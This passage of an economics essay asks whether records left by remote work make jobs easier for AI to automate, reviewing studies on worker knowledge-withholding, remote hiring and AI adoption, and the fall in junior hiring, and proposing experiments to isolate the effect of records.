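An employer with every legal right to its records may still depend on the company that stores them. According to McLaughlin and Palazzolo's *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data*, Salesforce, which owns Slack, has blocked other software firms from searching or storing Slack messages even if the customer permits it. A bank could therefore be unable to let an outside AI system search its Slack messages, although it controls the data under Slack's own policy.

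### How workers respond

Collecting a record can change the work it describes. Leonardi and another organisation scholar, Jeffrey Treem, use "behavioural visibility" to mean how far others can observe people through their digital data. In their 2020 paper *Behavioral Visibility*, they discuss how people manage what such data shows when they know others can see it. In 2024, for example, the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to appear to be working.

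Employees who game a performance measure want to look busy. Those who expect a machine to learn their job have a different reason to distort the record, because a clear account of how they work could make them easier to replace.

Suppose the bank offers its support agent a $500 bonus for a full guide to spotting fraud. She thinks the guide would raise her chance of losing her job by two percentage points, and that losing it would cost her $40,000. Her expected loss is $800 (0.02 × $40,000), which is more than the bonus, so she will write something vague and collect the bonus if she can. A $1,000 bonus would be enough to get a full guide from her, but only if the bank could tell a good guide from a bad one.

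An agent has less reason to withhold what her colleagues also know. If ten agents know the same warning signs and one writes them down, the other nine gain nothing by keeping quiet. Employers should therefore find common knowledge easy to collect. Knowledge that only one person has is harder to get, and an AI system is less likely to have learned it from general training.

Workers can withhold what they know, move conversations off the record or add false information to the records. False information is often the easiest of these for a developer to deal with. The developer can filter out mouse movements that a program makes every minute, and a wrong explanation may stand out among a thousand right ones. But when people move a conversation to a private phone, the records show no sign that anything is missing.

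In the refund example, suppose the support agent used to type the reasons customers gave her by phone into each ticket, so a machine trained on the tickets could in principle match all her decisions. If she stops because she has heard that the bank is training a machine, the machine can match at most 60% of them, even though the bank still collects just as many tickets.

People move conversations off the record even when the law requires their employers to keep records of them. Since 2021, US financial regulators have fined banks and brokers more than $2 billion because employees discussed business on personal phones and messaging apps that the firms did not archive. Most of those employees probably did this for convenience and weren't thinking about AI. Workers who think the archive threatens their jobs have a stronger motive to keep their conversations out of it.

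Office staff can avoid leaving a record by walking to a colleague's desk. Remote staff have to phone or use a private app, which takes slightly more effort and may break company rules. Remote work could therefore make it harder to withhold knowledge once collection begins. This is one of the few ways location might directly affect the trace. The difference is probably small, because almost everyone has a private phone.

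Some records are hard to distort. A support agent has to answer customers in the company's chat window, and her ratings fall if she answers badly. Code has to run, and invoices have to add up. Withholding information therefore does the most damage to records of explanations and internal discussion, which workers can leave out without immediately failing at their jobs.

Archives from before about 2023 are likely to be more candid than later ones. Employees of cielo24, for example, had little reason in the company's early years to expect that anyone would train an AI system on their jokes and complaints. An employer that announces a collection programme today gets newer records, but from people who know what the records are for.

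Collecting the records secretly would avoid the problem only until someone found out. Meta's staff knew about its programme from the start, but Quartz noted reports from May that it collected more than they had been told. Such discoveries can make employees suspicious of their employer's other systems, including those that only store their messages.

An employer could instead give employees a reason to share what they know. It could pay them whenever an agent uses their guide, or promise two years of job security to anyone whose work the agent takes over. Either would raise the cost of automation, and a promise helps only if workers believe it. Meta promised not to use MCI data to assess performance, but this did not address workers' fear of being replaced, and its layoffs in the same season made it harder to reassure them.

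### Local knowledge and central control

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author of the customer-support study, and the economist Zoë Hitzig examine what happens if employers succeed in collecting workers' knowledge. The title comes from a 1945 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places and is scattered among the people who are there. Hayek concluded that decisions should stay with the people who have this knowledge, because a central planner cannot gather it all in time to use it.

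Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens both parts of this reasoning, because it can turn local knowledge into a form that others can store and transfer, and it lets the centre process far more information than managers could. They use an economic theory in which the person whose knowledge makes a business productive should control it if that knowledge can't be separated from them. For example, a shopkeeper who knows what each regular customer will buy should own the shop, because she would have less reason to keep learning under an outside owner. If software can learn the same things from sales records, a chain can run the shop without her, and ownership and control move towards the centre.

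In our bank, a branch manager might use her knowledge of local employers and their paydays to decide which late payments to forgive. If the bank can infer what she knows from transactions and her past decisions, head office can set the rule for every branch. She may keep her job, but she loses the discretion that made her hard to replace. Remote staff could lose their discretion in the same way if the firm's systems already hold more of their local knowledge.

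The argument depends on how much local knowledge the records contain. It works well for wage dates and buying habits, and less well for the shifting norms that Collins calls collective knowledge. AI can also move decisions from head office to branches. The support tool helped new agents most, so a firm might safely let junior staff in a branch handle cases that it used to send to specialists at head office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument is theoretical, and they do not measure which effect is larger.

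It also explains why withholding could persist. If employees lose control over the knowledge they make transferable, they have less reason to acquire local knowledge, just as the shopkeeper would learn less about her customers under an outside owner. If a bank takes over every rule its branch managers work out, fewer of them may bother to work out new ones a few years later.

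## Whether remote work has led to more automation

If remote work makes jobs easier to automate, employers that moved more of their staff to remote work should have automated more work than similar employers that did not. Economists can seldom observe firms automating tasks, so they study the content of job advertisements, whom firms hire and employment in each occupation.

### Remote hiring and later AI hiring

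The most direct test is in the August 2026 version of Schubert's *Organizational Technology Ladders*, which uses nearly all full-time jobs advertised online in the United States, excluding internships and jobs advertised by staffing agencies. For each of 87,032 firms, the study measures the share of advertisements that offered remote or hybrid work from 2021 to September 2022, a period chosen to end before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. It then measures the share of each firm's advertisements that mentioned generative AI tools or skills in the year to September 2024.

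Simply comparing the two shares would be misleading, since a firm that likes new technology may take up both remote work and AI. Schubert therefore needed something that pushed firms towards remote work for reasons unrelated to their taste for technology. Economists call this an instrument. Schubert's instrument is competition for workers. Many people value working from home, so a firm comes under pressure to offer it when other employers in the same cities can. Only a firm whose own jobs can be done from home is able to respond. The instrument multiplies the two, using Dingel and Neiman's classification and advertisements from 2019:

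pressure = teleworkability of jobs in the firm's cities × teleworkability of the firm's own jobs

Suppose teleworkability is 0.6 in one city and 0.4 in another. An insurer scoring 0.8 has a pressure of 0.48 in the first city and 0.32 in the second, a gap of 0.16. For a building firm scoring 0.2, the gap is only 0.04. Schubert controls separately for the city's score and the firm's score, which leaves the extra pressure that the first city puts on insurers compared with builders. Schubert attributes any matching difference in AI hiring to remote work.

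Across firms, a 10-percentage-point rise in remote hiring increased the share of job advertisements mentioning generative AI by 0.4 percentage points. Across occupations within the same firm, the increase was 0.7 points. Both effects are large for the period, when the average firm mentioned generative AI in 0.09% of its advertisements and only 3.6% of firms mentioned it at all.

The result holds when Schubert leaves out San Francisco, San Jose and Seattle, and when long commutes replace competition as the source of pressure. Leaving out technology firms halves the effect across firms but barely changes the effect within them. The instrument also does not predict which firms were already hiring more AI specialists between 2017 and 2019, as it would if it were picking out firms that had always liked new technology.

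The size of the estimates is harder to accept. Without the instrument, a 10-point rise in remote hiring is associated with only 0.035 points more AI hiring across firms and 0.005 points more within firms. Using the instrument makes the first figure about 12 times larger and the second about 140 times larger. Schubert's explanation is that firms that freely choose remote work tend to adopt AI more slowly, which hides the effect in a simple comparison.

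That may be part of it, but a gap this wide could also appear if the instrument affected AI hiring through something other than remote work. An insurer in a city full of office jobs may find more applicants who already use AI, or compete with more firms that use it. City controls remove influences that affect all of a city's firms equally, but not those that affect insurers more than builders. The test on 2017 to 2019 can't detect this either, because hardly anyone was hiring for generative AI then. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size.

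### Skills, systems and dissatisfied managers

In the year to September 2024, 16% of remote advertisements for technical writers mentioned generative AI, compared with 6% of all advertisements for the job. The employers that mentioned it had adopted AI but still wanted to hire writers.

Schubert attributes the link between remote work and AI mainly to skills. Firms pushed into remote work hired more computer staff, people with data and machine-learning skills, and managers. They also asked for more experience and hired less for repetitive roles. Firms that already had strong technical skills were more likely to adopt AI when their work was exposed to it.

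A simple model sets out when remote work makes AI more attractive to a firm:

C + gρD > gr

Remote work makes AI more attractive when *C* + *gρD* is greater than *gr*. *C* is the money saved by reusing remote-work systems for AI, and *g* is the amount of work AI would take over. Remote workers get more done by a fraction *r*, partly because they don't commute, but the quality of their decisions falls by a fraction *ρ*. *D* measures how much the job depends on good decisions. Suppose *g* is 0.2, *r* is 0.1, *ρ* is 0.2 and *D* is 0.4. Then *gρD* is 0.016 and *gr* is 0.02, so if reuse saves nothing, remote work makes AI slightly less attractive. If reuse saves 0.01, the total of *C* + *gρD* rises to 0.026 and remote work makes AI more attractive.

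None of these terms measures how much of its work a firm has recorded. Schubert counts "data assets" among the things a firm can reuse, so a useful archive could be part of *C*. But the study measures hiring, so it cannot separate the value of old records from the value of a good data engineer.

Schubert also found that a 10-point rise in remote hiring raised AI hiring by about 1.0 point at firms that later ordered staff back to the office, compared with 0.4 at other firms. Schubert suggests that managers who found remote work unproductive turned to AI to reduce their need for remote work. The evidence is thin, because fewer than 1% of the firms had a known return-to-office mandate, and the list of mandates comes from a crowdsourced website as of March 2025. If Schubert is right, the result fits the trace argument poorly, because a manager's dissatisfaction does not add to the firm's records.

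The most direct evidence on the digital trace comes from earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. Schubert had a language model classify passages from the calls of about 15,000 firms between 2019 and September 2025, then check its answers for claims the text didn't support. When companies discussed investments to support remote work, more than a quarter mentioned data infrastructure and 16% mentioned cloud systems and remote access. In calls with evidence of AI adoption, companies mentioned earlier machine-learning or analytics work as a help 47% of the time, existing data infrastructure 44% and existing cloud systems 29%.

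"Data infrastructure" could mean ten years of customer chats or sales figures. The instructions to the language model had no category for records of employees' work. They had a category for preparing data for AI, which covered fine-tuning and retrieval, and 18% of calls about AI investment fell into it. Some companies were therefore feeding their own data to AI systems, but the classification does not show whether the data were product catalogues or transcripts.

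### A result that did not last

In an April 2025 draft, Schubert reported larger effects of remote work on AI hiring, 0.6 points across firms and 2.2 points within them. Part of the difference may arise because the draft mostly counted only fully remote jobs. When the newer version counts only those jobs, the effects are 0.5 and 1.0 points.

In the draft, Schubert also examined the reverse question of whether AI reduces remote hiring. Schubert compared the tenth of firms most exposed to generative AI with a group of other firms, weighted so that its remote hiring had followed the same path before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, remote hiring at the exposed firms fell by about 19% relative to the comparison group. UCLA Anderson Review repeated the figure and reported that AI appeared to be replacing remote jobs faster than office jobs.

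The August 2026 version leaves out the 19% result, which was the draft's main evidence that AI was reducing employers' demand for remote workers. The draft also noted that remote hiring had fallen back most in the occupations that adopted generative AI fastest, which supports the same conclusion. But the 19% result had two weaknesses. The exposed firms had cut hiring of every kind, though remote jobs fell most. Remote hiring was also falling from its pandemic peak at about the time ChatGPT came out, and firms whose remote hiring had moved together until then could have cut back at different speeds even without AI.

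### The fall in junior hiring

Other researchers have looked for signs of automation in the hiring of junior workers, whose routine tasks AI might take over first. Lambert and Schindler collected data on 243 million new hires, mostly from online résumés, and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. In 2019, about two-thirds of new hires in each country were junior by their definition. That share began to fall in late 2022 and dropped to 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level.

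They compared how much junior hiring fell between 2017–19 and 2023–25 in occupations with high and low scores for remote work and for AI exposure. These are the same two scores that had a rank correlation of 0.77. The table gives the change in percentage points for an occupation one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher on each score. "Together" means the analysis included both scores at once.

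| Outcome | Remote work alone | Remote work, together | AI alone | AI, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior share of hires, by state and occupation | −1.69 | −1.42 | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Junior share of hires, within firms | −1.88 | −1.57 | −1.59 | −0.45 |
| Advertisements asking for three years' experience or less, by state and occupation | −1.04 | −1.12 | −0.63 | +0.11 |
| The same advertisements, within firms | −1.29 | −1.17 | −1.03 | −0.15 |

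Each score seems to explain the fall when analyzed alone, but when both are included, remote work keeps most of its effect and none of the four AI effects can be distinguished from zero. This happens because the scores overlap. An occupation one standard deviation higher on AI exposure is typically about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher on remote work, so an analysis with only the AI score also picks up about two-thirds of the remote-work effect. In the first row, adding the AI effect (−0.41) to 0.67 times the remote-work effect (−1.42) gives −1.36, almost exactly the −1.34 found for AI exposure alone.

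Financial analysts are about one standard deviation above the average for remote work, and construction carpenters are about one below it. The estimates imply that by 2025, compared with carpenters, about one in 20 financial analyst hires had shifted from junior to senior positions.

Lambert and Schindler repeated the test with data on which firms had offered remote work. They matched firms with similar scores on both remote work and AI exposure, then compared those that advertised at least one remote job in 2021–22 with those that did not. The junior share of hires fell 1.3 points more at the firms that advertised remote jobs, or 1.0 point more after further adjustment for the two scores. This is better evidence than the occupation scores, though a firm may have offered remote work because it already planned to rely on experienced staff.

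### Supervision and learning without machines

Lambert and Schindler explain the pattern with a model that contains no automation. A firm hires a junior partly for what the junior will be worth later:

V = (s + λW) ÷ (r + λ + δ)

*V* is the value of a junior to the firm and *W* is the value of a senior. The yearly surplus *s* is what remains of a junior's output after wages and supervision costs. Each year the junior has a chance *λ* of becoming a senior and a chance *δ* of leaving. The interest rate is *r*.

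Suppose our bank earns a surplus of $2,000 a year from a junior support agent and values a senior at $60,000. If *λ* is 0.25, *δ* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.05, the junior is worth (2,000 + 15,000) ÷ 0.5, or $34,000. If the team then goes remote and supervision costs $3,000 more a year, the surplus becomes a loss of $1,000. *λ* also drops to 0.2 because juniors learn more slowly, so the junior is now worth (−1,000 + 12,000) ÷ 0.45, or about $24,400. If recruitment costs are the same for juniors and seniors, the junior share of the bank's hires falls from 36% to 29% without any automation.

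Experiments support the assumptions. Engineers who sat near their teammates received more feedback, and the gains were largest for younger engineers and those newer to the firm. As the model implies, the gap between senior and junior starting pay also widened more in occupations with more remote work, but not in those with more AI exposure.

The results do not rule out automation, however. The remote-work score might predict better than the AI score which junior tasks AI can take over, because it identifies jobs done entirely through a computer. If so, part of the effect that Lambert and Schindler attribute to supervision would come from automation made easier by the work being digital. The timing is some evidence against this, since employers in the state-level data on job advertisements began asking for more experience around 2020, well before ChatGPT. But the junior share of hires began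 to fall in late 2022, which fits an AI explanation about as well as a delayed response to remote work.

The comparison also measures remote work more directly than AI. The remote-work score reflects what employers offered, while the AI score is a language model's judgement of what AI could do. Lambert and Schindler had no comparable data on which firms used AI. When two causes overlap, the better-measured one tends to appear more important in the analysis.

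Lambert and Schindler tested whether random error in the AI score could make their analysis wrongly credit remote work. They created artificial data in which AI exposure caused the whole fall, then added random error to the score as large as the true differences between occupations. The analysis wrongly credited remote work in only 4.8% of runs for hires and 2.2% for advertisements. This makes random error a less likely explanation, but the score may be systematically wrong, since its ratings date from 2023 and don't distinguish between AI helping workers and replacing them. Lambert and Schindler say their findings concern only the relative hiring of juniors and seniors up to 2025, and do not rule out strong effects of AI on employment.

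### Young graduates without jobs

Unemployment data support the same explanation. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York study compared occupations that can be done remotely, such as software development, with those done in person, such as nursing. Between 2017–19 and 2022–24, unemployment in remote-capable jobs rose by about 1 percentage point among young graduates but fell slightly among graduates aged 29 and over (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In jobs that can't be done remotely, there was little gap between the age groups, and people without degrees showed a similar pattern.

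Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, estimate that remote work can explain 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates. They think companies avoid hiring beginners for remote teams because managers find it harder to train and mentor new staff at a distance. The firm they studied closely had a stricter return-to-office rule than other technology companies, which they believe allowed it to keep mentoring in person and hiring young people.

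The 64% figure assumes that remote work caused the gap between remote-capable and other jobs. Many remote-capable jobs are also exposed to AI, so the argument that remote work was the cause depends heavily on timing. According to Lambert and Schindler, the rise began before generative AI spread and was concentrated in jobs that can be done remotely, not in those most exposed to AI. But ChatGPT was available for most of 2022–24, so AI could still have contributed to the rise.

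The difference between age groups matters more for the trace argument, because an employer's archive contains the work of experienced staff as well as beginners. If AI systems had learned whole jobs from these records, experienced workers should have lost jobs too, yet their unemployment fell. AI could still have taken over some tasks that employers used to give to beginners.

### Evidence that AI is replacing beginners

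The best-known study on that side is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which uses American payroll records. According to Lambert and Schindler's summary, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to that of workers the same age in the least exposed occupations.

The figure already accounts for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a fall in orders or higher borrowing costs, but not for changes that affect some occupations in a firm more than others, as remote work would. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reported that the decline was not driven only by computer jobs or by occupations suited to remote work. A fall among exposed workers whose jobs can't be done from home would be hard to attribute to remote supervision. The two studies also measure different things, the number of young people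 in jobs and the junior share of new hires.

Starting from firms known to use AI would be a stronger design than relying on occupation scores alone. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger identified companies that advertised for people to integrate generative AI into their work. Lambert and Schindler report that junior employment at those companies fell, mainly because they hired fewer juniors, not because they dismissed them or promoted them faster. But if Schubert is right that remote work leads firms to adopt AI, these companies were probably more remote than average, so remote work could still explain both their AI adoption and the fall in junior employment.

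Schubert's finding also complicates Lambert and Schindler's analysis. If remote work led a firm to adopt AI, and AI then took over some beginners' tasks, part of the effect they attribute to remote work would be automation that remote work had set off. In the data up to September 2024, this seems to account for little of the effect, because so few firms mentioned generative AI in their advertisements. It may account for more now, because employees often use AI without any mention in an advertisement and the models have improved greatly.

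Studies of actual AI use have found smaller effects than studies of exposure to AI. Lambert and Schindler cite Danish research by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who linked surveys of AI use to official records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

### Exposure and lost jobs

Employment hasn't reliably fallen even where AI exposure is high. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, compares predictions with what happened to American jobs between 2019 and 2024. The predictions are Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities from the 2010s and newer scores that Microsoft researchers derived from 200,000 conversations with Copilot, the company's AI assistant.

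In the 38 occupations with the highest Copilot scores, employment rose by 335,800 jobs, or about 4%. In the 35 with the lowest scores, which are mostly manual, employment fell by about 1%. Frey and Osborne's older scores were somewhat better predictors of employment changes. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk occupations and 6% in the moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in the low-risk ones.

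Broady and colleagues conclude that exposure "does not map mechanically onto job loss", at least in the short run. But their averages give every occupation the same weight, so small occupations can distort them. Without fashion models, whose employment rose by 131%, the average for high-risk occupations would be about −6%, the same as for moderate-risk ones. The data also end in 2024 and can't separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic and other changes in demand.

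Combining their employment figures with Schubert's data on advertisements shows how much remote occupations differ from one another:

| Occupation | Advertisements offering remote work, year to September 2024 | Change in employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 30% | −51% |
| Technical writers | 30% | +9% |
| Political scientists | 25% | −1% |
| Writers and authors | 23% | +4% |
| Management analysts | 22% | +26% |

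Telemarketers and technical writers were equally likely to be offered remote work, and both usually leave good records, telemarketers in call logs and recordings and technical writers in every version of a manual. Yet employment halved among telemarketers and grew among technical writers. Five occupations are too few to settle the question, and telemarketing may have declined for reasons unrelated to AI. But remote work and full records were not enough to reduce technical writers' employment in these years, even though language models were already good at writing.

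### How to isolate the effect of the record

None of these studies measures how much of their work employers kept a record of. Schubert describes an ideal experiment in which similar jobs at similarly innovative firms differ only in how much remote work they happen to get. That experiment would show the combined effect of everything remote work changes, including skills, supervision and software. To test whether the digital trace makes work easier to automate, an experiment would have to vary how much of the work is recorded and hold those other factors constant.

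All the work on online freelance marketplaces is remote and passes through one platform, but a fall in writing jobs there would not show whether stored records caused it. A client can replace a freelancer with a chatbot without having kept anything the freelancer wrote. A better test would compare clients who post the same kind of job. If records matter, clients with hundreds of finished commissions on file should stop hiring sooner than new clients with none. Long-standing clients may be loyal to their freelancers, however, which would hide some of the effect.

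The cheapest test would take place inside one firm and change nobody's work. Our bank could give three copies of the same AI model 0, 1,000 and 100,000 of its old chats, then test each copy on the same 10,000 new tickets. If the copies correctly closed 60%, 61% and 62% of the tickets, the old chats would hardly matter, whereas results of 40%, 55% and 70% would mean they matter a great deal. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer support lacked this comparison.

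A similar test could show whether the extra records from remote work make automation easier. Trip.com randomly chose which employees could work from home two days a week, and this hybrid group sent more messages. Researchers could give one copy of a model the hybrid group's records and another copy the office group's, then test both on the same new tasks. If the first copy did no better, the extra messages would have added nothing a machine could use.

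These tests would show whether a record makes automation technically easier, but not whether firms then automate more. Testing that would require an employer to vary which records it keeps. The bank could randomly choose half of its support teams to keep their chats, and delete the other teams' chats once the complaints period ended. Within each half, some teams would work at home and some in the office. A year later, the bank would give each group an AI system with access only to that group's records, and measure the share of tickets each system closed without human help at the same error rate.

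If the trace matters, teams with kept chats should be ahead. The claim about remote work also needs the record to bring a larger benefit at home than in the office:

extra benefit = (home, kept − home, deleted) − (office, kept − office, deleted)

Suppose automated systems close 50% of tickets for home teams with saved chats, 45% for office teams with saved chats, and 30% for home or office teams without them. Saved chats then add 20 percentage points for home teams and 15 for office teams. Only the 5-point difference supports the conclusion that remote work makes a job easier to automate by leaving a fuller trace.

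Measuring a difference this small would take a very large employer. If the share of tickets closed typically varies by 8 points between similar teams, the usual formula gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 8² ÷ 5², or about 40 teams in each half, for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect of keeping chats. The estimate of the extra benefit is noisier because it combines four groups instead of two, so detecting 5 points there would take about 80 teams in each group, or 320 in all.

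The bank would also have to tell every team the same thing about recording. If only the teams whose chats were kept knew that a machine might learn from their chats, they could start leaving out what they know, and the results would reflect their caution as well as the value of the record. Comparing countries with different privacy laws would avoid the need for an experiment, but those countries also differ in their customers, wages and rules on dismissal.
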